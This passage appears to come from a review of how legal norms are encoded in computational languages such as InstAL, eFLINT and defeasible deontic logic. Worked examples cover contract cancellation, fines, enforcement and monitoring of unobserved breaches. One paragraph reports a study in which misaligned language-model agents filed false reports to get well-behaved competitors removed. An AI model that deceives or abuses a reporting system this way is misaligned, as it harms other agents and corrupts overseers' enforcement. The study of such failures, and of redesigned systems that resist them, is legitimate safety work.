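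The "may" in article 541 gives the injured party a power, although in ordinary English the word suggests permission. A buyer who announces a cancellation without meeting the conditions still has a contract. Drafters use "may" for both powers and permissions, so the encoder has to check how the law treats the act when a condition is not met.

The program uses an outside event, cancel, for the buyer's announcement and an institutional event, cancellation, for its legal effect. These two rules, in slightly simplified form, connect them:

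```
cancel(buyer) generates cancellation(buyer)
contractViolationSeller(seller) initiates pow(cancellation(buyer))
  if contract(seller,buyer), paid
```

The first is a counts-as rule, and it works only if the buyer has the power to cancel. The second gives the buyer that power when the seller breaks the contract, provided that the buyer has paid. The full rule gives the buyer permission to cancel along with the power to do so.

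The program has no calendar, so some timekeeper has to report each deadline to it as an outside event. The program therefore does not check whether two weeks is a "reasonable period", and would accept a second deadline of two minutes. De Vos and colleagues ran the events of the case in order and got these results.

| Event | Date | What changes | Can the buyer validly cancel afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
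| Start | | The seller has the jewellery and the buyer has the money | No |
| Sale | Earlier | A contract exists. The buyer must pay and the seller must deliver | No |
| Payment | 30 September | The seller has the money, and the buyer's duty to pay ends | No |
| Payment deadline | 30 September | Reminders become permitted | No |
| Delivery deadline | 30 September | The seller breaks the contract, and the first duty to deliver ends | Yes |
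| Demand | 30 September | The seller has a new duty to deliver | Yes |
| Second deadline | 14 October | The seller breaks the contract again, and the new duty ends | Yes |
| Cancellation | 15 October | The contract is cancelled, and the seller must repay the money | No, it is already cancelled |
| Repayment | Later | The buyer has the money, and the duty to repay ends | No |

The cancellation is valid because the state on 15 October includes the buyer's power to cancel, so the announcement generates the institutional event and the contract ends. It is also lawful, since the buyer had permission and no violation occurred. De Vos and colleagues conclude from the absence of a violation that the buyer could legally cancel, but strictly, that absence shows only that the cancellation was lawful. The evidence that it was valid is the institutional cancellation in the trace.

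In principle, an attempt to cancel could have four outcomes.

| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| With power | The contract ends | The contract ends, and a violation occurs |
| Without power | The contract continues | The contract continues, and a violation occurs |

This program can produce only the top left and bottom right outcomes, because its rules always grant and remove the power and the permission together. If the buyer announced a cancellation on 29 September, the program would correctly keep the contract in force, but it would also record a violation, even though Article 541 only makes a premature notice ineffective and doesn't prohibit it. A modeller who counted violations in a large simulation would therefore count buyers who gave notice too early as lawbreakers. To avoid this, the encoder could permit the announcement from the start and make only the power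 depend on the seller's conduct.

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. The program lets the buyer cancel as soon as the first deadline passes, on the evening of 30 September, although Article 541 first requires a demand and a further period. Simulated buyers would have no reason to send demands, and sellers would lose the second chance that the article gives them. The jewellery case doesn't reveal this because the buyer does everything the article requires. The encoder could correct the problem by creating a separate violation for the second deadline and making the power to cancel depend on it.

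Other conditions in the program also differ from the law:

- **The sale.** The program creates a contract only if the seller already has the goods and the buyer already has the money. Under article 555, the two promises are enough. A jeweller who agrees to sell a ring that she still has to order is bound by the contract, but in the program no contract exists. The encoding has made a physical condition for delivery into a condition for a valid sale. The delivery rule already checks that the seller has the goods, so the encoder could delete the check from the sale.
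- **Payment before cancellation.** The buyer gets the power to cancel only after paying. This works when both sides have to perform on the same day, since a seller can usually refuse to deliver to a buyer who doesn't offer the money. However, a buyer who has agreed to pay in December should be able to cancel if the seller misses a September delivery and then ignores a demand. The program does not allow it.
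- **The demand.** All the other acts of the parties have a matching institutional event, which needs power. The demand does not, so it always takes effect if the goods are undelivered. Even a demand to someone who has sold nothing would create a duty to deliver.

The published trace also contains a small error. After the repayment, it lists the money as belonging to both buyer and seller, although a published rule should have taken it away from the seller.

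These faults do not change the answer in the jewellery case, but they would matter in a simulation where agents look for the easiest way to reach their goals. The program also has only one yes-or-no fact for "paid" and one for "transferred", so it cannot track two sales at once. In InstAL, the usual solution is to run a new copy of the institution for each group of parties.

### How eFLINT treats an act without permission

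eFLINT makes the same distinction between physical and legal acts with different tools. An ordinary act in eFLINT, such as granting a permit, is an institutional action. Since version 3, released in 2023, a programmer can also declare a physical action with the keyword "Physical" and connect it to an institutional one with "Syncs with". In the auction example from van Binsbergen and colleagues, the physical action of raising a hand syncs with the institutional action of placing a bid.

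When a bidder raises a hand, the physical action and the bid happen in a single step, and the physical action inherits the bid's preconditions and effects. The connection runs only from the raised hand to the bid, so a bid made by telephone would not imply a raised hand. The rule also calculates the price. In the example, a watch has a minimum price of 100, and each new bid adds 20. Alice, Bob and Chloe raise their hands five times in all, with Bob last, so when the auctioneer ends the bidding, Bob has a duty to pay 180.

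Raising a hand counts as placing a bid only if the person is a bidder and an item is on display, conditions much like Searle's "context C". A spectator who waves to a friend has raised a hand but has not placed a bid. The program would count the same wave from a registered bidder as a bid.

Conditions on a physical action limit what an agent can do, while conditions on an institutional action limit what it is permitted to do. A physical action is permitted unless it triggers an institutional action that is not permitted. An application can therefore limit the choices it offers its users or simulated agents to the physical actions that are possible at that moment, including illegal ones. The Clingo-based interpreter, which the Dutch data exchange uses, does not yet distinguish between physical and institutional actions.

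Since version 3, an act performed without permission always takes effect, and the program records a violation. Programmers previously had to use the keyword "Force" to get this result. Van Binsbergen and colleagues made the change to separate permission from power, and version 4, the current one, keeps it.

Under the present rule, if an official grants a permit to a resident who has not paid, the resident has a permit and the official has committed a violation. This may be what the town wants, since residents could not otherwise rely on the permits they receive. But the rule also applies to the clause "Holds when official", which was supposed to give officials the power to grant permits. If Ana's neighbour performs the act, the program records a violation and still creates the permit, whereas in law the act would have no effect.

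To represent a lack of power, the encoder has to attach a condition to the effect itself:

```
Creates permit(resident) When Holds(official)
```

Now a permit comes into existence only if the person granting it is an official. The clause that ends the application and uses up the payment needs the same condition. The other preconditions still affect only whether the act is permitted, so an official's mistake about the payment does not make the permit void. If the by-law did make such permits void, the encoder could write "When Enabled" and name the act, which would make the effect depend on all the conditions.

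The change could also alter the meaning of older encodings. In the 2020 encoding of GDPR article 16, a bank may confirm rectification only once all its processors use accurate data about the customer. If someone ran those rules unchanged under version 3 or 4, a bank could end its duty to rectify by confirming falsely. The program would record one violation for the false confirmation, but the customer's address would still be wrong, and the bank would have no duty to correct it unless she made a new demand. A simulated bank programmed to avoid work might well confirm falsely.

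Omissions by the encoder therefore cause opposite errors in InstAL and eFLINT. In InstAL, an institutional event cannot occur until the program grants the power for it, so if the encoder forgets to grant that power, a valid act has no effect. In eFLINT, an act takes effect unless the encoder restricts its effects, so a forgotten restriction lets an invalid act take effect. If article 541 were encoded as an eFLINT act with the demand and the expired period as ordinary preconditions, a buyer could violate them and still end the contract on the first day.

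## How are duties, deadlines and sanctions encoded?

An act takes one step. When an official grants Ana a permit, the program checks the preconditions and changes the state. A duty lasts longer, and it can be breached without anyone acting. A library member who has to return a book within two weeks is doing nothing wrong if she has it on day 10, but is in breach if she still has it on day 15. The encoder therefore has to specify when the duty begins, how the member can fulfil it, how long she has, and what follows if she doesn't.

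### The parts of a lasting norm

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) lists six components of such a norm, drawn from earlier work. The paper is for designers of social simulations, where agents often have to react to one another's breaches. Its example is a ban on littering in a plaza. The last column of the table gives the same components for a library loan.

| Component | Litter in a plaza | Library loan |
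|---|---|---|
| Activation | A visitor enters the plaza | The library lends the book |
| Deactivation | The visitor leaves | The loan ends |
| Fulfilment or violation | Violation: dropping litter | Fulfilment: returning the book |
| Deadline | None | The end of day 14 |
| Repair | Picking the litter up | Returning the book late |
| Punishment | None if the visitor picks the litter up | A fine |

The litter rule needs no deadline because dropping a can breaks it at once. An obligation needs one because, without it, a member who has kept a book for ten years still hasn't failed to return it. InstAL's obligations contain the required event, the deadline and the violation, while other rules cover repair and punishment.

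### Testing a norm on a trace

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a conditional norm with four parts:

(C, Z(φ), D, S)

C is the condition that triggers the norm, φ is the behaviour in question, D is the deadline and S is the sanction. Z is either O, for an obligation, or F, for a prohibition. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, leave out the sanction and define exactly when a trace of states s₁, s₂, …, sₘ breaks the norm:

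- A trace breaks an obligation if C is true at some state sᵢ, D is true at sᵢ or a later state sⱼ, and φ is not true at any state from sᵢ to sⱼ, counting both ends.
- A trace breaks a prohibition if C is true at some state sᵢ, φ is true at sᵢ or a later state sⱼ, and D is not true at any state strictly between them.

In the library example, C is "Ana borrows the book", φ is "Ana returns the book", D is "day 14 ends" and S is a fine of 5 euros.

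| State | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Ana borrows the book | Ana borrows the book |
| s₂ | Ana returns the book | Ana still has the book |
| s₃ | Day 14 ends | Day 14 ends |
| s₄ | Nothing more happens | Ana returns the book |

In both traces, the condition is true at s₁ and the deadline at s₃. Trace A has a return at s₂, so it complies. Trace B has no return from s₁ to s₃, so it breaks the norm, and Ana owes the fine even though she makes a return at s₄.

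A return in the same state as the deadline is in time, because the definition includes both ends of the interval. Including s₁ causes a problem if the encoder stores "Ana has returned the book" as a fact that stays true. When Ana borrows the book again, the fact left over from the first loan immediately fulfils the new obligation, so she can never be late. The act of lending therefore has to delete that fact. A simulation that stops on day 13 will report no late books, because the deadline never occurs in its trace.

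An obligation of this kind requires φ only once before the deadline, so it suits returning a book but not keeping to a speed limit. In a 2018 example, Dell'Anna and colleagues oblige a car to have a speed below 50 km/h, with leaving the road as the deadline, but do not define exactly what counts as a violation. Under the 2021 definition, a driver could fulfil this obligation by briefly slowing to 49 km/h. A prohibition on exceeding 50 km/h gives the intended result, because a driver who exceeds that speed even briefly violates it.

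Since the sanction is a separate part, a modeller can change the fine without changing the rule. In another example from the 2018 paper, a road ten kilometres long has a limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros, and the system's designer wants no car to stay on it for more than 35 minutes. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, so that the trip takes 30 minutes, or cut the fine to 5 euros, so that more drivers break the limit. Either change might get cars off the road in time. But if the simulation is meant to test a statute, a rule that achieves its aim only when drivers break it counts as a failure.

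Checking a trace takes time proportional to its length, but proposing a norm is much harder. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is NP-complete to find a norm that every undesirable trace breaks and no desirable trace breaks, so no known method is fast in every case.

### From a breach to a fine

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presents a programming language for imposing sanctions on breaches as well as defining them. Its example is a railway station where, to avoid queues, nobody checks passengers individually before they reach the platform. The program has three kinds of rule.

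| Kind of rule | In the station |
|---|---|
| Effects of acts | Entering puts a passenger on the platform, with or without a ticket. Buying gives the passenger a ticket. Boarding moves the passenger from the platform to the train |
| Counts-as rules | Being on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary breach. Being on the train without a ticket counts as a breach with a special marker, viol⊥ |
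| Sanction rule | The ordinary breach leads to a fine of 10 euros |

Each time a passenger tries to act, the program goes through four steps.

1. It works out the physical facts that the act would produce.
2. It applies the counts-as rules to those facts to find any breaches.
3. If the special marker is among them, it refuses the act, and the passenger stays where she was.
4. Otherwise it accepts the act and applies the sanction rules.

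The program uses two methods to implement the policy that passengers need tickets. On the platform it uses enforcement, which means letting passengers break the norm, then detecting the breach and responding. On the train it uses regimentation, which makes the norm impossible to break. Dastani and colleagues compare the special marker to a gate.

*On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) expresses the difference between regimentation and enforcement as two properties of a run. If b stands for a breach and s for its sanction, regimentation means □¬b (a breach never occurs), and enforcement means b → ◇s (if a breach occurs, the sanction is eventually applied).

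In their introduction, Dastani and colleagues describe a different policy, with a fine for being on the platform without a ticket and a higher fine for being on the train without one. The published program does not implement this policy, because it blocks boarding. To get rising fines, the encoder would replace the special marker with a second ordinary breach and give that breach its own sanction rule, such as a 50-euro fine.

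| What the passenger tries | Published program | Version with rising fines |
|---|---|---|
| Enter without a ticket | On the platform, fined 10 euros | On the platform, fined 10 euros |
| Board without a ticket | Refused, still on the platform | On the train, fined another 50 euros |

The two versions would give a transport authority very different figures. In the published program nobody travels free, and all revenue from fines comes from the platform. With rising fines, some passengers may decide the risk is worth taking.

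The language treats a fine as a physical fact, like standing on the platform. That makes sense if the system charges the passenger's credit card automatically, as in the introduction's example. But in most legal systems a fine is a duty to pay, which the passenger can also breach. To represent this, an encoder needs to model the fine as a new duty with its own deadline instead of a completed payment.

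The program also stores the fine as a single yes-or-no fact. If a modeller extended it to cover return journeys, a passenger with one fine could dodge every later fare without being fined again, because "fined 10 euros" would already be true. Mellema and Dignum avoid this by labelling each violation with the norm, the agent who broke it, the time the norm began to apply and the time of the breach. A visitor who throws three cans on the ground at different times therefore commits three violations.

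Their logic still has trouble with overlapping obligations because it allows only one pending deadline per norm. For example, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until she has paid May's or May's deadline has passed, so a landlord can't use the logic in May to determine what she will owe in June. In a language like eFLINT, where duties are facts, an encoder could attach the month to each duty and keep both months' duties in the state.

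### What happens after a breach

The law often gives someone who has broken a duty a second duty in its place, such as repairing the damage, and punishes only those who fail at that too. Encoders call this a reparation chain. Mellema and Dignum build one for the plaza by linking two norms:

| | First norm | Second norm |
|---|---|---|
| Begins when | The visitor enters the plaza | The visitor breaks the first norm |
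| Ends when | The visitor leaves | The visitor has repaired the breach |
| Content | Do not drop litter | Pick the litter up before leaving |
| If the visitor breaks it | The second norm begins | The visitor must pay a fine |

A visitor who drops a can and picks it up has still broken the first norm, so the trace differs from that of a visitor who never dropped anything. A simulation should therefore distinguish compliance, a breach followed by repair, and a breach without repair. If it counted both kinds of breach together, a rule that works mainly through repair would look like a failure.

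Under Article 541 of the Japanese Civil Code, when a seller fails to deliver jewellery on time, the buyer may demand delivery within a second period and cancel the contract if the seller misses that deadline too. The article imposes no fine. The second period starts only if the buyer makes the demand, and he may prefer to wait. An encoding that started this period automatically after the first breach would therefore leave out the buyer's choice.

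Sanctions can also cause breaches. Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe a driver who goes through a red light and has the fine taken directly from her bank account. If the payment takes the account below the agreed limit, she also breaks the bank's rules and owes it a fee. A program that applies its counts-as rules once and then its sanction rules once will move on without checking for this second breach. They propose repeating both sets of rules until nothing changes, although some rules would then keep triggering each other forever.

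Real authorities don't check for breaches after every act, and a program can imitate this by running its checks separately from the agents' actions. If a shopper in a supermarket without cameras takes something without paying and returns it before the next check, the program finds no breach, though it would have found one by checking after each act. The modeller also needs a guarantee that the program eventually applies any rule that stays applicable, since otherwise it could postpone a fine indefinitely.

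### Norms for the enforcers

In the station program, sanctions follow automatically. More often a person has to impose them, such as a ticket inspector, and the inspector may not bother. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that using enforcers therefore requires more norms: an inspector who lets a breach pass, or who punishes somebody innocent, is now in breach as well. They summarise the problem with a formula for implementing a set of norms X:

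Implement(X) = Enforce(X \ Regiment(X))

The procedure takes the norms in X, removes those whose violations the system automatically blocks or sanctions, and adds norms about enforcing the rest. The added norms need implementing in turn, so the process ends only at a level where the system automatically blocks or sanctions violations of every norm.

Grossi and colleagues use a small game between an agent and an enforcer to show one way to end the regress in which each enforcer needs another enforcer. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if the enforcer rewards it and 0 if the enforcer punishes it. The enforcer gets 1 for responding correctly and 0 otherwise. The only stable outcome is that both comply, because in every other case at least one would do better by switching. This result depends on something that reliably rewards the enforcer for correct decisions, so enforcement at that level is automatic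 again.

Mellema and Dignum end the process differently. In the plaza, anyone who sees a visitor litter must call the visitor out before leaving, and anyone who sees a bystander fail to do so must call out the bystander. If this norm also applies to breaches of itself, one norm is enough for every level. It still relies on bystanders complying, so if everyone in the plaza were indifferent, there would be many breaches and none would have consequences.

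Enforcers may also abuse their position. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report each other for breaking norms, and any report removed the accused agent from the simulation. Agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against competitors, and in two of three environments the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The redesigned systems score each agent's reliability over time and raise the penalty for repeated misbehaviour. The best of them halved the rate of wrongful removals while removing as many bad agents.

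### When does blocking a breach misrepresent the law?

Blocking avoids all these complications, but it doesn't work for every norm. Grossi and colleagues give the example of returning library books within two weeks, which no system can force a member to do. Blocking is also more awkward for obligations than for prohibitions. Bench-Capon observes that a system can forbid one of five possible actions by removing it, but to require one it must remove the other four. A simulated person with a duty would then have no choice but to fulfil it.

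The law usually leaves a forbidden act possible, sometimes for good reason, even where a modeller could block it. In Bench-Capon's railway, suppose the westbound train is stuck in the tunnel and only the eastbound train can reach its passengers. A driver who goes in slowly to reach them breaks the rule but does the right thing. If the model has deleted that move, the driver can't rescue the passengers, and the modeller can't learn how the rule works in an emergency.

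*NormGym* (2026), which tests how well a newcomer can learn a community's hidden rules, defines a norm as something that classifies behaviour as permissible or impermissible and is backed by observable sanctions rather than physical constraints. Under this definition, a rule that nobody can break does not count as a norm.

Blocking is still reasonable in several situations. It can test what would happen under full compliance, as when Bench-Capon checks that no sequence of lawful moves leads to a crash. It also suits settings where a real barrier exists, such as a station with ticket gates or an online marketplace that disables forbidden commands. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between blocking and sanctioning as an architectural decision for software agents that run buildings, because a single check of the building's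 design before construction cannot cover the decisions these agents make daily. It is also correct to block a legal effect when the agent lacks the power to produce it, as when Ana's neighbour signs a permit form.

Modellers also have to decide how to represent a blocked attempt. Grossi and colleagues delete the forbidden move, so the agent can no longer choose it. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) describes norms that instead loop the move back to the state where it began, so the agent can attempt it but nothing changes. The second design suits simulations in which failed attempts use up time or give other agents information.

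### Checking a condition after the act

Sometimes nobody can tell beforehand whether an act will break a norm. Grossi and colleagues use the example of a rule against throwing a six with a die. Ordinary blocking would have to forbid every throw. Their alternative is a "retarded precondition" (a delayed one), which lets the player throw and has the system undo the throw if it comes up six.

In the notation of dynamic logic, where [α]⊥ means that nobody can perform α, the two approaches look like this:

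| Approach | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocking | φ → [α]⊥ | In situation φ, nobody can perform α at all |
| Delayed precondition | φ → [viol \| α]⊥ | In situation φ, nobody can perform α in a way that ends in a breach |

The station program already does this on a small scale, since it works out the result of boarding before deciding whether to refuse. Some real laws do something similar over a longer period. Grossi and colleagues imagine a country that treats people as non-resident for tax when they leave, and checks three years later whether they have really gone. If a person has come back, the country retracts the consequences of leaving.

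Undoing the throw of a die is simple, but the taxpayer's case is much harder because she and many other agents have acted for three years on the assumption that she owed no tax. Returning the simulation to the day she left would also erase those acts. Since the law changes her past legal position but not what people did, a better encoding keeps the trace as it is and adds a new event at the three-year check, with a debt for the unpaid tax as its postcondition.

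### Finding breaches that nobody observed

A sanction also depends on somebody finding out about the breach. Bench-Capon notes that rewards can shift this burden, because people who want a reward will supply the evidence that they complied. When the authority punishes instead, it has to find the evidence itself, and it can seldom watch everything. Traffic police, for example, put speed cameras in only a few places.

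*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) uses preconditions and postconditions to infer information about the acts a monitor misses. The monitor combines the acts it observes with what must be true before and after each act. In the paper's example, three robots move between six offices, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step, and every robot has to move at every step.

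At the start, robot 1 is in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. The cameras then record only robot 1 going from A to B. At the next step, they record robot 3 going from A to B. The monitor can now reason as follows.

- **Robot 3** must have been in A before its second move, because being there is a precondition of leaving. It started in E, so its unseen first move was from E to A. Robot 1 was in A when that step began, so robot 3 broke the norm.
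- **Robot 2** could have gone from D only to A or E. Both were occupied, so it broke the norm whichever it chose, although the monitor can't tell which office it entered.

Criado and Such call the first kind of finding an identified violation and the second a discovered violation. The monitor would have missed both without this reasoning.

The study compared two methods of inferring unseen acts. Full reconstruction searches for every combination of unseen acts that fits the known facts, and keeps only the acts that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so the method works only for small cases. Approximate reconstruction lists each robot's possible acts separately, which is much faster but can miss conclusions that depend on how the acts combine.

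In the main experiment, simulated robots chose their moves at random for 100 steps, and the researchers repeated the simulation 100 times with randomly generated buildings. The larger buildings had between 3 and 500 offices and between 2 and 250 robots. The table gives the percentage of violations each monitor detected in these larger buildings.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | Approximate method: identified | Approximate method: discovered |
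|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was also feasible in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, it found 68% of the violations, while the approximate method identified 67% and discovered another 5%. A monitor that used only observed moves found 32%.

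Inference helps much more when the agents have few options. In the larger buildings with the fewest corridors, the approximate method identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% from observation alone. With every possible corridor in place, it identified 49% and discovered another 7%, compared with 42% from observation alone. A second set of experiments, with randomly generated acts and norms, showed the same pattern. Inference raised detection from 53% to 98% with two possible acts, but only from 31% to 39% with 128. People usually have many more options than the agents in these experiments, so the gains in legal simulations would probably be closer to the smaller ones.

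The robots also moved at random, whereas someone who wants to break a rule will choose the corridor without a camera. The method assumes that the monitor has a complete list of possible acts and that only the agents' acts change the state. If the encoder left out a corridor from D to an empty office, the monitor would report robot 2 for a breach it might not have committed.

Unperformed duties are harder to detect than forbidden acts. One observation is enough to prove that a robot entered an occupied office, but Criado and Such's monitor must know what every agent did at a given step to prove that nobody performed a required act. Otherwise, it records the result as unknown. A simulated authority with partial information will therefore tend to detect more people who break prohibitions than people who neglect duties, even if both groups are the same size.

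Robot 2 had no lawful option, because it had to move and both offices open to it were occupied. Criado and Such leave responsibility aside, but suggest that such cases can reveal a badly designed norm or an agent that got itself into the situation, like a driver who overtakes lawfully and can then finish only by speeding. If a modeller connects the monitor directly to a sanction rule, the program will fine robot 2 for this unavoidable breach.

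## How are exceptions, vague terms, missing facts and amendments handled?

A fair version of the robots' norm would excuse a robot that had no lawful move. Statutes contain many such exceptions, which are hard to fit into a plain list of conditions. So are deliberately vague words, unrecorded facts, and amendments that leave an old rule in force for some cases. An encoder can handle each of these in several ways, and the choice can change who wins a dispute.

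### An exception for minor breaches

Japan's contract law reform, in force since 1 April 2020, added an exception to article 541 of the Civil Code, on which the undelivered jewellery case is based. In Japanese Law Translation's English version, *Civil Code (Act No. 89 of 1896)*, the new proviso removes the power to cancel after a failed demand if the non-performance is "minor in light of the contract and common sense trading practices".

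The old wording seemed to allow cancellation for any breach, but courts had already refused it for unimportant ones, as Japan's Ministry of Justice explained when it presented the change. Its examples are a computer with a faint scratch on the case and one sold without a warning that long continuous use could overheat and damage it. An encoder who worked only from the old text would have let buyers cancel in cases where the courts would have refused.

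The proviso also requires measuring the breach at the end of the period set in the demand. Suppose a seller has delivered none of 200 chairs by the due date but 199 by the end of that period. The breach was serious at first but may now be minor, so the encoding has to test the later state.

One way to encode the exception is to add it to the preconditions. Iwakawa, Otsuka and colleagues (2024) set out the law this way in the web supplement to a Japanese civil law workbook, listing five requirements for cancellation: there is a contractual obligation, the debtor has failed to perform it, a reasonable period has passed since a demand, the breach is not minor, and the creditor is not to blame for it. A programmer could turn this list directly into code, and a reader can see all the requirements in one place.

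The list has two drawbacks. It makes "not minor" look like something the buyer has to prove, whereas Japanese courts generally expect the party who relies on a proviso to prove the facts behind it. It also makes the encoder repeat exceptions. The requirement about blame comes from article 543, which limits cancellation under article 541 and in the seven situations where article 542 allows a party to cancel all or part of a contract without a demand. The encoder therefore has to write the same exception into eight rules, and correct all eight if the legislature changes it.

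The alternative is to keep the main rule and the exception separate, as the article does, and to record which one wins.

### How defeasible deontic logic ranks rules

In defeasible deontic logic, contrary evidence can defeat a conclusion. Cristani, Olivieri and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Law in a Multi-Agent System*, chose this logic for a planned simulator of new laws. It takes the agents' acts as facts and derives the institutional facts, obligations and permissions that follow.

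A theory in this logic has three parts, written D = (F, R, >). F is the set of facts in the case, R is the set of rules, and > is the superiority relation, which ranks one rule above another. There are three types of rule:

| Type | Symbol | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | → | Gives a conclusion as certain as its conditions | A sale is a contract |
| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | Supports a conclusion that contrary evidence can defeat | A buyer whose demand has failed can cancel |
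| Defeater | ↝ | Blocks the opposite conclusion without proving anything itself | A minor breach stands in the way of cancelling |

Cristani and colleagues leave strict rules out of their formal definitions, because a defeasible rule with no opposing rules behaves like a strict one. Obligation rules can also contain reparation chains.

Article 541 and its proviso need two rules and a ranking:

```
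r1: breach, demand, period-over  ⇒  can-cancel
r2: minor-breach                 ⇒  not can-cancel
r2 > r1
```

The logic proves a conclusion such as "can-cancel" if it is one of the facts. Otherwise, it must pass three tests:

1. The opposite conclusion is not one of the facts.
2. At least one defeasible rule for the conclusion is applicable, meaning that the logic has already proved all the rule's conditions.
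3. Every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a condition that the logic has refuted, or ranks below some applicable rule for the conclusion.

Refuting a claim here means showing that it cannot be proved. In the jewellery case, nothing suggests that the breach was minor, so the logic refutes "minor-breach" and discards r2. No applicable rule then conflicts with r1, so the buyer can cancel. The table compares this case with several versions of the scratched computer case, assuming that the buyer demanded a replacement and the period has ended.

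| Case | Can the logic prove that the buyer can cancel? | Can it prove that the buyer cannot? |
|---|---|---|
| Undelivered jewellery | Yes | No |
| Scratched computer | No | Yes |
| Scratched computer, without the ranking r2 > r1 | No | No |
| Scratched computer, with r2 as a defeater | No | No |

As the third row shows, the logic draws neither conclusion when a conflict is left unresolved, so a forgotten ranking is easy to miss. Cristani and colleagues illustrate exceptions with a rule that permits people to cross at a zebra crossing and another that forbids it when the light is red, but they do not rank the two. Under their own proof conditions, it would then be impossible to prove either that a pedestrian at a red light may cross or that the pedestrian must wait.

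The defeater in the last row is closer to the wording of the proviso, which says only that the main clause does not apply. The difference matters if another rule depends on the result, such as a rule that a buyer who cannot cancel must pay the price. The defeater never triggers that rule, because failing to prove that the buyer can cancel doesn't prove that he can't. The logic is less strict about obligations and permissions, where a refuted obligation counts as the absence of one.

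A separate exception can also block too much. Article 540 recognises that a contract may give a party the right to cancel. Suppose the buyer of the computer negotiated a clause allowing him to cancel for any scratch. The proviso in article 541 should not affect this clause, but r2 conflicts with every rule that concludes "can-cancel", including a rule for the clause. The encoder has to rank the clause above r2 or give the conclusions narrower names, such as "can-cancel-under-541". Preconditions avoid this problem because the clause is a second, independent way to gain the same power.

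eFLINT offers something in between. Since version 2, released in 2021, a programmer can add a precondition to an existing act from a separate file, so the main clause and the proviso can stay apart in the code as they do in the statute. But every precondition must still hold, so the exception becomes one more item on the list, and there is no ranking by which a later rule could override it. For a condition on validity, like this one, the encoder also has to attach the exception to the act's effects, since an eFLINT act without permission still takes effect.

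### Who decides what "undue delay" means?

"Minor" and "reasonable period", which appear in the same article, are open-textured terms, meaning legal expressions left vague on purpose. Ranking the rules therefore does not settle whether a scratch is minor. Iwakawa and colleagues judge whether a period is reasonable by the content of the obligation and other circumstances. They also consider it enough that a reasonable time has passed since the demand, so an encoding that checks only the date the buyer named could give the wrong answer.

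The "undue delay" in article 16 of the GDPR is another such term. When Ana asks her bank to correct her address, an encoder could determine the moment of breach in three ways:

| Encoding | When the bank is in breach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | When a person reports that the delay has become undue | Somebody has to judge every case |
| Fixed threshold | When, say, 30 days have passed | The circumstances no longer matter |
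| Specialised term | When the period set for this kind of request has passed | Each setting needs its own definition |

The published eFLINT encoding of article 16 relies on a person to report whether a delay is undue, but the encoder still has to specify whose delay the report covers. The auction example by van Binsbergen and colleagues uses a single yes-or-no fact for an undue delay in payment. If two winning bidders owed money, a report about one of them would put both in breach. The encoding of article 16 avoids this by attaching the delay to a particular controller and data subject.

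Human input is also impractical in a simulation with 10,000 requests. The modeller could add a simulated judge, but would still have to give it a threshold for deciding when a delay is undue.

Article 12(3) of the GDPR requires controllers to tell people what they have done about a request without undue delay and in any event within one month, which they can extend in complex cases. The month is an outer limit, and a delay can be undue well before it ends. If the encoder uses the month as the definition of undue delay, a simulated bank programmed to save money will correct every address on the last day, and the simulation will show perfect compliance. The same phrase also has a different limit elsewhere in the GDPR. Article 33 gives controllers 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the authority, so one number for the whole regulation would be wrong. A modeller who needs a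 number can at least run the simulation with several and check whether the conclusions change.

The third approach leaves the term abstract in the general encoding and defines it for a particular setting. Van Binsbergen and colleagues list support for this among eFLINT's requirements. A bank could keep the GDPR rules in one file and specify in another that taking ten working days to change an address is "undue delay". If the second file adds a violation condition to the duty, it can only make the duty stricter, because meeting any one violation condition is enough for a breach. To give itself more time than the general file allows, the bank would have to redefine "undue delay".

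Some people argue that programmers should not encode such terms at all. Legislators leave them vague so that officials and courts can weigh the circumstances, and a threshold removes that judgement. There may also be no correct threshold. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes every encoding as an interpretation and notes that, in some jurisdictions, only the courts can give an authoritative one, and only for the provisions used in disputes that reach them. Nobody there could confirm that 30 days is the right reading of "undue delay" until a court had ruled on a similar case.

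*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes a German rule that lets hospitals offer certain operations only if they expect to perform a minimum number of them. Health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were nevertheless entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64%. A program that checked only the number would have rejected every site below the minimum. Bae concludes that the insurers' judgement cannot be encoded, and cites Yermukhametova and colleagues (2026) for the general argument that open-textured standards resist encoding. The figures show that the number alone doesn't decide the matter, but they don't rule out that a richer set of rules could predict the insurers' decisions better, although predicting a judgement is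 different from having the authority to make it.

One reply is that an encoding can include a vague term without defining it. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) proposes official digital versions of laws in which discretionary and evaluative elements "remain visible as such", instead of being turned into fixed rules without notice. This answers the objection for a system that helps an official, because the official makes the judgement, but a modeller who simulates officials still has to give them some way to decide.

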